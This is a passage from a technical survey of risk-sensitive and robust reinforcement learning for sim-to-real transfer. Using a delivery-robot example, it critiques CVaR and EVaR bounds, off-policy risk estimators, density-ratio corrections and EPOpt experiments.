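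Their second set limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal law to $\ln\kappa$. They claim that the worst CVaR at level $\alpha$ over this set equals the entropic value at risk (EVaR), the worst mean over all distributions within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence, at level $\alpha/\kappa^{1/\alpha}$. The claim fails even for a single random step. If the set around the robot's simulator is just large enough to include the real crash rate of 1%, the worst CVaR at 5% is 80, but the EVaR is 38. In other cases the error is on the unsafe side. If the nominal crash rate is 1% and the set is just large enough to include 5%, the worst CVaR is 0, but the EVaR is about 10. The derivation counts the negative terms in an average of log-ratios in full, even after the adversary has given them no weight.

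The most useful idea in the paper is a budget $\kappa(s,a)$ that varies with the state and action, so an engineer can distrust the simulator more on a busy street than on an empty road. But Ni and Lai plan with these budgets using the method of Chow and colleagues. If every budget is 1, their objective reduces to ordinary CVaR, so Hau's counterexample applies directly.

A separate question is how many simulator samples a robust planner needs. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (2022) bounds the number for an algorithm that estimates the simulator's law from samples and plans against perturbations of it. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value over $H$ steps, a sample size of order

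$$\frac{(1+\lambda)^2H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, apart from a dimension and a logarithm. The constant $\lambda$ limits how much the perturbation can change when the estimated law changes. More samples make the centre of the ambiguity set more precise but don't help to choose its size.

### Entropic risk and linear systems

Entropic risk has a dual form too, with a penalty in place of a hard limit. In Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, it is the basis of a robustness guarantee:

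$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log E_P\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big]=\min_Q\Big\{E_Q[Z]+\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,P)\Big\}$$

The adversary may choose any distribution $Q$ of runs but incurs a penalty for its divergence from the simulator's distribution $P$. Real mean return is therefore at least the simulated entropic risk minus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\beta$. For the delivery robot, the divergence is 0.0081. The lower bound is 99.0, the true mean, at $\beta$ = 0.016, but it falls to 92 at $\beta$ = 0.001 and 62 at $\beta$ = 0.1. The bound is therefore tight only if the risk parameter $\beta$ suits the size of the simulator's error.

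Noorani and colleagues also bound the probability of a low return. If returns are at most $R_{\max}$, the simulated entropic risk is $J$, and the divergence is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$P^{\text{real}}(Z\le z)\le\frac{R_{\max}-J+\epsilon/\beta}{R_{\max}-z}$$

At $z$ = 0 and $\beta$ = 0.016, this gives an upper bound of 1% on the robot's crash rate, which is again the true value. The result is stated for policies that are optimal for entropic risk, but the proof works for any policy. The divergence is measured over whole runs, so errors at successive steps add up.

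Entropic risk is especially convenient for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where control theorists call the problem risk-sensitive linear quadratic Gaussian control. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) presents a learning algorithm for this problem, motivated by the sim-to-real gap. It proves that the algorithm converges to the optimal controller, and that it still ends up close to that controller when there are small disturbances at each learning step. A shorter version, *A Reinforcement Learning Look at Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2023), contains the same kind of guarantee. These theorems cover disturbances to the learning process, but they don't cover how much a wrong model changes the risk of the finished controller, which the dual form addresses.

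Caution has an upper limit in such systems. If a disturbance $x$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and costs $x^2$, its entropic cost is

$$-\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln(1-2\beta\sigma^2)$$

which becomes infinite when $\beta$ reaches $1/(2\sigma^2)$. Beyond that point the adversary can increase the variance faster than the penalty grows. The designer can't buy protection against arbitrarily large errors by raising $\beta$.

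### Narrowing the set with real observations

An ambiguity set of fixed size stays just as pessimistic after a million real runs. Bayesian methods replace it by a probability distribution over transition laws, the posterior, which narrows as data arrive. In Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, the agent learns in simulation while batches of observations come in from the real environment. Each batch updates the posterior. The agent then continues learning with a Bellman update that applies VaR or CVaR to the uncertainty about the law:

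$$V(s)=\max_a\ \rho_{p\sim\phi_{s,a}}\big(E_{s'\sim p}[r+\gamma V(s')]\big)$$

Here $\phi_{s,a}$ is the posterior for that state and action, and $\rho$ is the risk measure. The inner average over next states is an ordinary mean, so the agent is averse to uncertainty about the transition probabilities but not to randomness in the outcomes. For example, suppose an engineer starts with a uniform prior over the robot's crash rate and uses CVaR at 5%. After 100 real deliveries with one crash, the value is 94.3. After 10,000 deliveries with 100 crashes, it is 98.8, and with more data it approaches the real mean of 99. The calculation doesn't use the real CVaR, which is 80. This method therefore doesn't estimate tail risk, though it does prevent overconfident plans when the simulator's parameters are poorly known.

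Wang and Zhou prove that the gap to the true mean value shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of observations of the least observed state-action pair. The constants are too large for practical use. Even with two states and $\alpha$ = 5%, the bound holds with 95% probability only after about two million observations of each pair. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, the error bound is then still five times the largest possible value.

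Their prior also helps with the zero-probability problem. It starts with a count of one for every possible next state, so it never rules out a transition to a listed state, even if the simulator never produces that transition. But in a problem with 1,000 states, this is a very strong assumption. If 100 real observations all lead to the same next state, the posterior still gives the other 999 states a combined probability of 91% on average.

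*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) adds caution about random outcomes. It applies an inner risk measure to that randomness and an outer one to the uncertainty about the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose crash rates of 0.2% and 1% are equally plausible for the delivery robot. CVaR at 5% is 96 at the first rate and 80 at the second. An outer CVaR at 50% averages over only the worse half of the models, here the one with the 1% crash rate, so it gives 80.

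Applying a single CVaR to both kinds of uncertainty gives 88, because the average crash rate is 0.6%. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* takes this single-layer approach and proves a counterpart of Chow's equivalence for it. Its adversary may reweight both the agent's beliefs about the model and the transitions, as long as no history becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. As Han and colleagues argue, two layers are easier to interpret because the engineer can set the two kinds of caution separately. But they apply both layers again at every step, so the result is a nested risk, which depends in the same odd way on how chance is spread over the steps.

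The source of the data matters more than the number of layers. Han and colleagues prove that their posterior converges to the true law of the training environment. If that environment is a simulator, the posterior converges to the simulator's law, and the outer layer stops protecting the agent against differences between the simulator and reality. Wang and Zhou's posterior doesn't have this problem because it uses real observations.

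### The objection that robust policies are too conservative

Critics of worst-case planning say it gives up too much performance to guard against worlds that are unlikely to exist. Su (2025) writes in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* that rectangular sets tend to produce policies with poor returns when model errors are minor. Wang and Zhou, and Han and colleagues, give similar reasons for preferring Bayesian methods.

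How much a planner loses by being cautious depends on the alternatives. Suppose the delivery robot could take a long detour with a certain return of 90. A planner that allows for $k$ = 5 values the old route at 80 and chooses the detour. If the simulator is right, this choice loses 6 points of CVaR at 5% and almost 10 points of mean return. If crashes are five times as common, it gains 10 points of CVaR. On CVaR alone, the detour is worth taking if the chance of such an error is above 37.5%. A worst-case planner doesn't use this probability, so it takes the detour even if the chance is one in a thousand.

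Too large a set can also keep the planner from telling good options from bad ones. At $k$ = 25, the bound on real CVaR at 5% is the simulated CVaR at 0.2%, which is 0 for every route with a simulated crash rate of 0.2% or more. A route with a simulated crash rate of 0.2% therefore gets the same bound as one with a rate of 20%.

One reply is to use a set with a better shape. In the example of the icy street, a set of ten models with one icy street each gives the correct crash rate of 3.6%. Planning with such sets is hard in general, but Chow and colleagues cite work by Mannor and others showing that it is tractable if the set limits how many transitions can go wrong in a run. Another reply, from Su, is to weight each plausible model and maximise the weighted average return. Finding the best policy is NP-hard here as well, and Su's algorithm guarantees only a local optimum. This approach also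 gives up most of the protection, since an average over models can hide a disastrous model just as an average over runs can hide a crash.

A third reply is that robust training need not sacrifice much performance. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) proves that a policy trained against the worst simulator in a class has a nearly optimal sim-to-real gap, which depends only on how complex the class is. Experiments with robust training methods such as EPOpt, which trains on the worst runs from many simulators, address the same question. But no guarantee that depends only on the simulator class can hold for a real system outside it. For example, if no simulator in the class contains reversing cars, the trained policy may still choose the car park.

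## Estimators that correct simulated risk with logged real data

Robots in service leave records, and those records can contain crashes that the simulator never produces. But they come from whatever policy the robot was following at the time, which is seldom the one the engineer wants to evaluate. There are two ways to correct for such a mismatch, and both start from the probability of a run:

$$P(\text{run})=P(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

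The importance weight of a real run logged under an old policy $\pi_0$ is how many times likelier the run would be under a new policy $\pi$. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the weight is the product of the ratios $\pi/\pi_0$. For a simulated run of the new policy, the weight is how many times likelier the run would be in reality than in the simulator. The policy's probabilities cancel here, leaving the product of the ratios $P_{\text{real}}/P_{\text{sim}}$.

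An engineer can reweight logged runs without knowing the physics, using the probabilities with which the robot chose its actions, which its software can record. To reweight simulated runs, the engineer has to estimate the ratio of real to simulated transition probabilities.

### Off-policy risk assessment

The first correction can reveal the crash risk in the car park, where the robot crashes in 3% of real runs but never in the simulator. Suppose the robot has made 10,000 real deliveries, choosing the car park at random with probability 0.1 and the old route otherwise. To evaluate a policy that always takes the car park, the engineer gives old-route runs a weight of 0 and car-park runs a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The log contains about 1,000 car-park runs with 30 crashes. With a weight of 10, these count as 300 crashes in 10,000 runs, which matches the true rate of 3%. The estimated CVaR at 5%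 also matches its true value of 40.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for any risk measure by first estimating the whole distribution of returns. If $w_i$ is the weight of logged run $i$ and $Z_i$ its return, the estimated probability of a return of at most $z$ is

$$\hat F(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{Z_i\le z\}$$

The engineer then computes the mean, the variance or the CVaR at any level from $\hat F$. A bound on the largest error in $\hat F$ limits the error in all of these at once. The error in CVaR is at most $B/\alpha$ times the largest error in $\hat F$, as it was for errors in a simulator. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) develops the approach for problems with a single decision, and *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues,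 2021) proposes the estimator above for whole runs.

The estimate $\hat F$ is unbiased, but it can exceed 1 because the weights average 1 only in the long run. Clipping it at 1 or dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ fixes this, but either introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows.

Chandak and colleagues' formula for CVaR can also give wrong answers. It adds up the weighted returns at or below VaR and divides by $\alpha$. For the delivery robot on its old route at 5%, the sum includes every run and comes to 99, so the formula gives 1,980, although the highest possible return is 100. The formula works when returns are continuous and each run carries little weight, but a single heavily weighted run at VaR can cause the same error. The maximisation formula avoids this problem.

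When returns are rewards, the engineer should count the bad runs rather than estimate the probability of a return above $z$ in the same way and subtract it from 1. For the 10,000 deliveries, counting crashes gives the car park's crash rate with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points. Counting safe arrivals and subtracting gives a standard error of 3.0 points, as large as the crash rate itself. Huang and colleagues recommend subtracting for the low tail of rewards, but their variance formula supports it only for costs, where the bad tail is at the top.

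### Effective sample size

Reweighted runs carry less information than the same number of runs of the new policy. Huang and colleagues prove that in large samples the error of $\hat F$ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{E[w^2]}{n}}$$

where the average is over logged runs, and that no estimator can do better by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems. So $n$ logged runs are worth about $n/E[w^2]$ runs of the new policy, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. In the car-park example $E[w^2]$ is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the 10,000 deliveries are worth 1,000, which is the number that went through the car park.

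Huang and colleagues also state a lower bound for CVaR, of order $\frac{B}{\alpha}\sqrt{E[w^2]/n}$. The bound can't hold with the same constant for every $\alpha$. If the old and new policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the plug-in estimate's average error is at most $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, which is below the bound when $\alpha$ is small. The proof compares two worlds in which the probability of a disaster differs by $\delta$, and assumes that their Kullback-Leibler divergence is at most $4\delta^2$. This is roughly true for probabilities between 15% and 85%, but at 5% the divergence is about $10.5\delta^2$, so the two worlds are easier to tell apart than the proof assumes.

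For a tail estimate, the relevant weights are those of the bad runs. The variance calculation for the plug-in estimate carries over, and it gives a standard error of at most

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha n/\bar w}}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight among the new policy's runs below VaR. The tail's effective sample size is therefore $n/\bar w$, and it can be very different from the usual one.

In the delivery robot example, the usual effective sample size is a poor guide to the precision of a tail estimate. With the weights from the first section, $E[w^2]$ is 1.03 and 1,000 simulated runs have an effective sample size of 969. But each crash has a weight of 5, so the estimate of the CVaR at 5% is only as precise as one from 200 real runs. If the engineer makes the simulator send the robot into the busy street in half of all runs, the usual effective sample size falls to 610. But each crash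 then has a weight of 0.2, so the CVaR estimate is as precise as one from 5,000 real runs.

### Long runs and missing actions

Weights multiply along a run, so the effective sample size can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the old policy took that action 95% of the time. A single different action gives the whole run a weight of zero, so 36% of logged runs are usable after 20 steps, and only about one in 28,500 after 200. *Marginalized Off Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* describes the variance of such estimators as generally too high for them to be useful on long runs.

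The weight of a simulated run is also a product, over its steps, of the ratio of real to simulated probability. If each ratio has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. After 100 steps it is about 50, so 1,000 simulated runs have an effective sample size of about 20.

No amount of data helps if the old policy never took the action in question. If the log contains no car-park runs, every weight is zero. Counting crashes then gives a crash rate of 0 and a CVaR of 100, so software that uses this method will report the car park as perfectly safe. Counting safe arrivals gives a crash rate of 100% and a CVaR of 0, and dividing by the sum of the weights means dividing by zero. Chandak and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the old policy had at least some minimum probability of taking each action the new one might take.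 An engineer can make this assumption true in advance by having the robot try each alternative in, say, 5% of cases, which limits the weight of a single decision to 20. For the car park, that means accepting some crashes during the trials.

### The doubly robust estimator

A simulator can reduce the noise in a reweighted log even if it is wrong. Huang and colleagues developed the first estimator of this kind for the distribution of returns over many steps. It starts with a model's prediction and uses the logged run to correct it. Let $\bar F(z\mid s,a)$ be the model's probability that the rest of the run returns at most $z$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\bar F(z\mid s)$ be its average over the new policy's actions. Without discounting, the estimate for a logged run, worked out from its last step backwards, is

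$$\hat F_t(z)=\bar F(z\mid s_t)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big[\hat F_{t+1}(z-r_t)-\bar F(z\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

After the last step, $\hat F$ is 1 if $z$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The final estimate averages $\hat F_1$ over all logged runs.

The model can't bias the result, as long as the engineer didn't fit it to the same runs. The old policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid s)$, and the weight multiplies the prediction by $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s)$. On average the subtracted term is therefore

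$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\,\bar F(z\mid s,a)=\bar F(z\mid s)$$

which cancels the first term exactly. This works for any $\bar F$, however bad. If the weights are wrong but the model is exact, the bracket averages zero and the estimate is again correct, which is why statisticians call such estimators doubly robust. If both are wrong, neither argument applies. That case is common in practice, because a log of human driving contains no action probabilities and the engineer has to estimate them.

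In the car-park example, plain reweighting estimates the mean return of 97 with a standard error of 3.0. Adding predictions from the faulty simulator, which predicts 100 for every car-park run, reduces the standard error to 0.55, and the estimate still averages 97. Most runs do return about 100, so the weighted log is needed only to estimate the difference between the actual and predicted returns.

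The gain for the tail is much smaller. If the simulator never produces a crash, it predicts a crash probability of zero, and the doubly robust estimate is the same as a weighted count of crashes. Even a perfect model would reduce the standard error of the CVaR at 5% only from 10.9 to 10.8, because nearly all the noise comes from which car-park runs happen to crash, and even a perfect model can't predict that. A bad model that predicted a crash in every car-park run would make the estimator the same as counting safe arrivals and raise the standard error of the crash rate to 3.0 percentage points.

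This example is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theory. The estimator removes noise from the old policy's random choice of actions, but not noise from transitions or rewards. With a perfect model, it has the lowest possible variance for an unbiased estimator, at least in problems where each state can occur at only one step. The model is more useful when runs are long, because once a run's outcome is settled, an accurate model makes every later bracket zero, so later weights add no noise.

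The estimator's error guarantee doesn't reflect these benefits, because it allows for the worst possible model. The guaranteed bound is proportional to the largest single-step weight raised to the power of the number of steps. For the car park's single decision, guaranteeing an error below one percentage point with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 billion logged deliveries, compared with about 11,000 under a normal approximation.

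### Tests of the estimators

Huang and colleagues tested the estimators on a cliff walk and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with runs of up to 200 steps. The cliff walk is a 4-by-12 grid in which the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off the cliff, and slips towards the cliff with probability 5%. In the diabetes task, a controller chooses among six insulin doses, earning 1 point while blood glucose is in range and losing 1 point when it is too high and 2 when it is too low. The old policies mixed the new policy with random actions. The experimenters built a model from half of the logged runs, applied the correction to the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

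Over 1,000 repetitions of the cliff walk and 100 of the diabetes task, the doubly robust estimators had lower errors than the methods that only reweight, both for the mean and for the CVaR at 25%. With very few logged runs, the model alone was sometimes better than both kinds of estimator. On the cliff walk, where higher returns are worse, the model estimated low returns well and high returns poorly, and the correction made up for the poor estimates.

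These results are better evidence about long runs than about rare disasters. An agent that takes ten steps along the edge of the cliff slips at least once in 40% of runs, so the worst quarter of runs would all include falls. The model also came from the logged runs, not from a separate simulator with its own faults, and its one deliberate error was a horizon of 201 steps instead of 200.

Chandak and colleagues use only reweighting but put more effort into error bars. They compute a confidence interval for $F$ at several chosen returns and join these into a band, using the fact that $F$ never decreases. The worst and best distributions inside the band give the lower and upper limits for CVaR. For example, if the band put the car park's crash rate between 1.9% and 4.1%, its CVaR at 5% would lie between 18 and 62. The method also works when the robot sees only part of the state, and when several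 old policies produced the log.

In tests on diabetes treatment, recommendations and a grid world, the limits for variance often needed a tenth of the data that an earlier specialised method required. The limits for CVaR took more data to narrow than those for the median, as expected from the factor $1/\alpha$. Even with 1,000 runs of the new policy, the standard 95% band extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, which allows an error of up to 86 points in the CVaR at 5%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the log, gave much narrower limits but no guarantee.

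A log can also go out of date. If the distribution function $F$ may have shifted by up to $\epsilon$ since the robot recorded the log, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by $\epsilon$ on both sides, which can lower the limit for CVaR by as much as $B\epsilon/\alpha$. For gradual change, they fit a trend to $F$ and extrapolate it. In a recommendation task with 1,000 past episodes and changing user interests, bands that followed the trend were more accurate than bands that ignored the change, which missed the future distribution.

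### Estimating the ratio of real to simulated transitions

Reweighting simulated runs is attractive when the policy is new but the simulator's mistakes are the same for every policy. Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, estimate the ratio $P_{\text{real}}/P_{\text{sim}}$ from transitions recorded in both environments. (A different kind of correction matches real and simulated trials one to one and uses the differences between them.)

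"Convex risk" in the title uses "risk" in a machine-learning sense, to mean the average of a convex loss that measures how badly a function fits the data, not tail risk. Katdare and colleagues estimate the mean return. They could also have used the same weights in the maximisation formula for CVaR, but did not try this.

Their method fits a positive function $g$ by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_j g(x'_j)-\frac1n\sum_i\log g(x_i)$$

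plus a penalty against overfitting, where the $x'_j$ are simulated samples and the $x_i$ real ones. For an outcome with real probability $p$ and simulated probability $q$, the average loss is $qg-p\log g$, which is smallest at $g=p/q$. For the delivery robot's crash that is again 5. Katdare and colleagues fit one such function to triples of state, action and next state, and another to pairs of state and action. Dividing the first by the second leaves the ratio of transition probabilities, even if the real data come from a different policy.

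They prove that the error of the fitted ratio shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data. This bound also grows with the largest true ratio. The bound on the resulting error in the mean return grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they kept most runs to about 100 steps. The theory assumes that all the ratios lie between two fixed limits, which rules out events that the simulator never produces, such as the reversing cars.

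An error in the weight is far more serious for the tail than for the mean. If the fitted weight of a crash is 2.5 instead of 5, the corrected mean is 99.5 instead of 99, but the CVaR at 5% is

$$100-\frac{1}{0.05}\times0.002\times2.5\times100=90$$

instead of 80. Small errors at each step can produce an error of this size. If each of 100 factors in a crash's weight is 1% too low, the weight falls from 5 to 1.8 and the CVaR comes out at 93.

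Worse, when there are few real data, the correction can move the estimate away from the true value. If the simulated sample contains crashes and the real one doesn't, which can easily happen with 100 real runs, the loss is smallest when $g$ is as low as the fit allows, so the simulated crashes lose nearly all their weight. The corrected CVaR would then be close to 100, compared with 96 from the uncorrected simulator. The method can improve a tail estimate only if the real data contain crashes, or if the simulator's error is in an earlier and more common event, such as entering the busy street.

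### Results on three simulated tasks and a robot arm

Katdare and colleagues first tested the method in grid worlds of up to 40 by 40 cells. The agent slipped with probability 30% in the simulator and 10% in the "real" world. The error in the fitted ratios fell with more data, and larger grids needed more data. Reweighting logged runs worked better when the new policy was close to the old one, while the ratio method worked for a range of policies.

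The estimator even beat an "oracle" that used the true ratios. Katdare and colleagues suggest that this is because nothing forces the fitted weights to average 1. Another possible reason is that the true weights are extremely noisy. In this grid world their mean square grows by a factor of 1.19 per step, and the test lasted 200 steps. A network that pulls the ratios towards 1 would be less noisy and could estimate the mean better, but it would be dangerous for a tail estimate because it would also reduce the weight of crashes that the simulator makes too rare.

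In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the simulator had gravity of 10 m/s² and the test environments had gravity between 7.5 and 15. The method closely matched true performance but became less accurate as the test environment differed more from the simulator. It did better than a model learned from the same data. In Reacher, a two-link arm, it predicted performance well even when the links were twice or half as long as in the simulator.

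The test on real hardware used a Kinova arm with seven joints, moving to five goals with ten runs for each. The arm's average return was −0.911. The simulator predicted −1.181, an error of 30%, and the corrected estimate was −1.095, an error of 20%. The correction of 0.086 is smaller than the standard deviations of the two estimates, 0.170 and 0.101. The simulator also underestimated the arm's return, so the test did not cover the dangerous case, in which the simulator overestimates it.

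### Weights for states instead of runs

Marginalised importance sampling avoids long products. It weights each visit to a state by how much more often the new policy gets there, whatever path led to it. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) reports that the method also greatly improves other estimators built on weights, including doubly robust ones.

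Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, combine it with a simulator. They split the weight of a state and action into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{visits by the new policy in reality}}{\text{visits in the real log}}=\frac{\text{visits in simulation}}{\text{visits in the real log}}\times\frac{\text{visits in reality}}{\text{visits in simulation}}$$

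Here "visits in simulation" and "visits in reality" both refer to the new policy. The first factor can be large, but samples are available from both of its distributions, so it can be fitted directly with the same loss as before. No real samples exist from the new policy, so the second factor has to satisfy a balance condition, which requires the reweighted visits to flow between states according to the real transitions. The second factor is harder to learn, but Katdare and colleagues expect it to be close to 1 if the simulator is good.

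That expectation is reasonable for most states but may be wrong for the dangerous ones. For the delivery robot in the busy street, the second factor is 5.

The follow-up's error bound no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. It again shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, not like $1/\sqrt n$ as Katdare and colleagues say, because one of its terms is the square root of a quantity that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A fixed error remains if the fitted functions can't represent the true weights.

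The tests compared the method with the simulator alone and with three methods that use only the log. The table gives each mean squared error as a multiple of the simulator's.

| Task | Best method using only the log | Log and simulator combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 0.40 | 0.039 |
| Cartpole | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Reacher | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.00007 | 0.00003 |
| Kinova arm (real) | 3.0 | 0.38 |

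In the first four tasks, the "real" environment is a second simulator with one setting changed, such as gravity or the length of a link. On the real arm, the improvement over the simulator was much smaller, and the log alone did worse than the simulator.

These are again errors in the mean return, and the method doesn't extend easily to tail risk. Suppose a run returns 100, less 50 for each of two possible penalties, and each penalty occurs in 10% of runs. If both occur in the same runs, 10% of runs return 0 and the CVaR at 10% is 0. If they occur in different runs, 20% return 50 and the CVaR is 50. The mean is 90 in both cases, and any other average that depends only on how often each penalty occurs is also the same in both. Huang and colleagues list the extension to risk measures as an open problem. Adding the reward collected so far to the state would solve it in principle, but would require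 as many extra states as it does in planning for static CVaR. The method does extend easily to the delivery robot, because the robot's return depends only on whether it reaches one state, the crash.

### Recent estimators

Recent work also tries to learn the return distribution directly, without long products of weights. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train a neural network to predict every quantile of the return. Quantile regression penalizes errors differently on each side of the prediction. For the 5% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 per point when the return is below the prediction and 0.05 per point when it is above, so the prediction that minimizes the average penalty has 5% of returns below it. Averaging the predicted quantiles from 0 to $\alpha$ gives the CVaR.

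Kuang and colleagues show that the method can estimate the whole distribution with the sample size that conventional methods need for a single mean. Their experiments emphasise more precise estimates of the mean, and the tail is still harder to estimate. The delivery robot's quantiles jump from 0 to 100 at the 1% level, and a network that puts the jump at 2% gives a CVaR at 5% of 60 instead of 80, while its mean is off by only one point. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers still understand little about how much learned quantiles vary from sample to sample, which an engineer would need to know to put error bars on a CVaR.

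Choosing among many policies by their estimated risk often favours one whose few relevant runs happened to go well. In the log of 10,000 deliveries, a shortcut that the robot had tried only 20 times would have a 54% chance of showing no crash even if it was as dangerous as the car park. The usual defence, called pessimism, is to rank policies by a lower confidence limit instead of the estimate. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies this to risk measures in problems with a single decision. With no crash in 20 runs, the 95% upper limit on the shortcut's crash rate is 14%, so the lower limit on its CVaR at 5% is 0.

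## Experiments in which a second simulator stands in for reality

Many of the corrections above need a number that an engineer rarely has, such as the real crash rate. Experimenters can get around this by using a second simulator in place of the real world. They train a policy in one simulator and test it in another that has, for example, a heavier robot or more slippery ground.

Researchers can measure the true risk in the second simulator as precisely as they like. For a robot that crashes in 1% of runs, about 40,000 runs are enough to estimate the CVaR at 5% with a standard error of one percentage point, and the crashes damage no hardware. Researchers can also increase the mismatch between the two simulators step by step until the policy fails.

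### EPOpt

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, set the pattern for this kind of test. Their algorithm builds on domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, and adds CVaR. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters from a distribution that describes the engineer's beliefs about the robot.
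2. Simulate one run of 1,000 steps with each set.
3. Sort the 240 returns and keep the worst $\alpha$ fraction, which is 24 runs at $\alpha$ = 10%.
4. Update the policy using only those runs. The update rule, TRPO, limits how far the policy can change at once.

Training was unstable when it began with only the worst runs, because the updates mostly discouraged bad actions and gave the policy little chance to discover good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all 240 runs for the first 100 iterations and the worst $\alpha$ fraction for the next 100. CeSoR later lowered $\alpha$ gradually for the same reason. EPOpt also needs a good baseline, an estimate of the expected return that the update subtracts from the actual return. Without one, performance dropped quickly once training switched to the worst runs.

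The two tasks use the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hopper is a one-legged robot with three joints, and the half-cheetah has two legs and six joints. Both earn reward for moving forward quickly and staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. A run ends early if the robot falls. In training, the hopper's torso mass averaged 6 and ranged from 3 to 9. Ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied.

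Policies trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at even slightly different masses. An EPOpt policy trained at $\alpha$ = 10% on masses centred on 6 did well at almost every mass tested. On the half-cheetah, a policy trained on the worst 10% also worked across the whole range of models.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested hopper policies on a grid of parameter values. A return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper moved forward for the whole run without falling, so the last column is an approximate failure rate inferred from the published percentiles.

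| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Tests below 2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single likeliest model | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 50–75% |
| Whole ensemble | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 25–50% |
| Worst 50% of runs | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 25–50% |
| Worst 20% of runs | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 10–25% |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 5–10% |
| Worst 5% of runs | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 5–10% |

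Randomising the parameters accounts for nearly all of the gain in the mean. Training on the worst 10% then lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. This is good evidence against the objection that making a policy robust must greatly reduce its performance.

Going from the worst 10% to the worst 5% did not help. The mean and the 10th percentile fell, and the 5th percentile hardly changed. At 5%, each update uses only 12 runs, which may be too few. But the 10th percentile also falls and then rises between the whole ensemble and the worst 20%, so differences of one or two hundred points may be noise from training.

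The percentiles are VaR figures and don't measure how bad the results below them are. If no return is negative, the average over the worst tenth of tests (CVaR at 10%) is between 809 and 2,233 for the policy trained on the worst 10%, and between 599 and 1,276 for the policy trained on the whole ensemble. These ranges overlap, so the table doesn't prove that EPOpt improved CVaR over training on the whole ensemble, though it probably did. EPOpt certainly improved CVaR over training on the single most likely model, because that policy's CVaR is at most 383.

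### Model error and luck

EPOpt's formula and its code define the worst $\alpha$ fraction differently. The formula takes the policy's mean return in each model and averages these means over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of models. The code uses one run for each model and selects the worst $\alpha$ fraction of these runs. A run can be among the worst because its model is difficult or because the robot was unlucky.

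Suppose that crash rates of 0.2% and 1% are equally plausible for the delivery robot, as in the earlier Bayesian example. At $\alpha$ = 5%, the formula gives 99, the mean return in the worse model, while the code pools the runs and gives 88. The code's objective can never be higher than the formula's, because the formula averages over luck first, which can only make the tail milder.

Luck also makes it harder to find the difficult models. Suppose the policy's mean return varies across models with a standard deviation of 10, luck adds a standard deviation of 30 within each model, and both are normally distributed. The worst 10% of models have mean returns 17.5 points below the overall mean, on average. But the worst 10% of runs come from models whose mean returns are, on average, only 5.5 points below it, so training concentrates more on luck than on model error.

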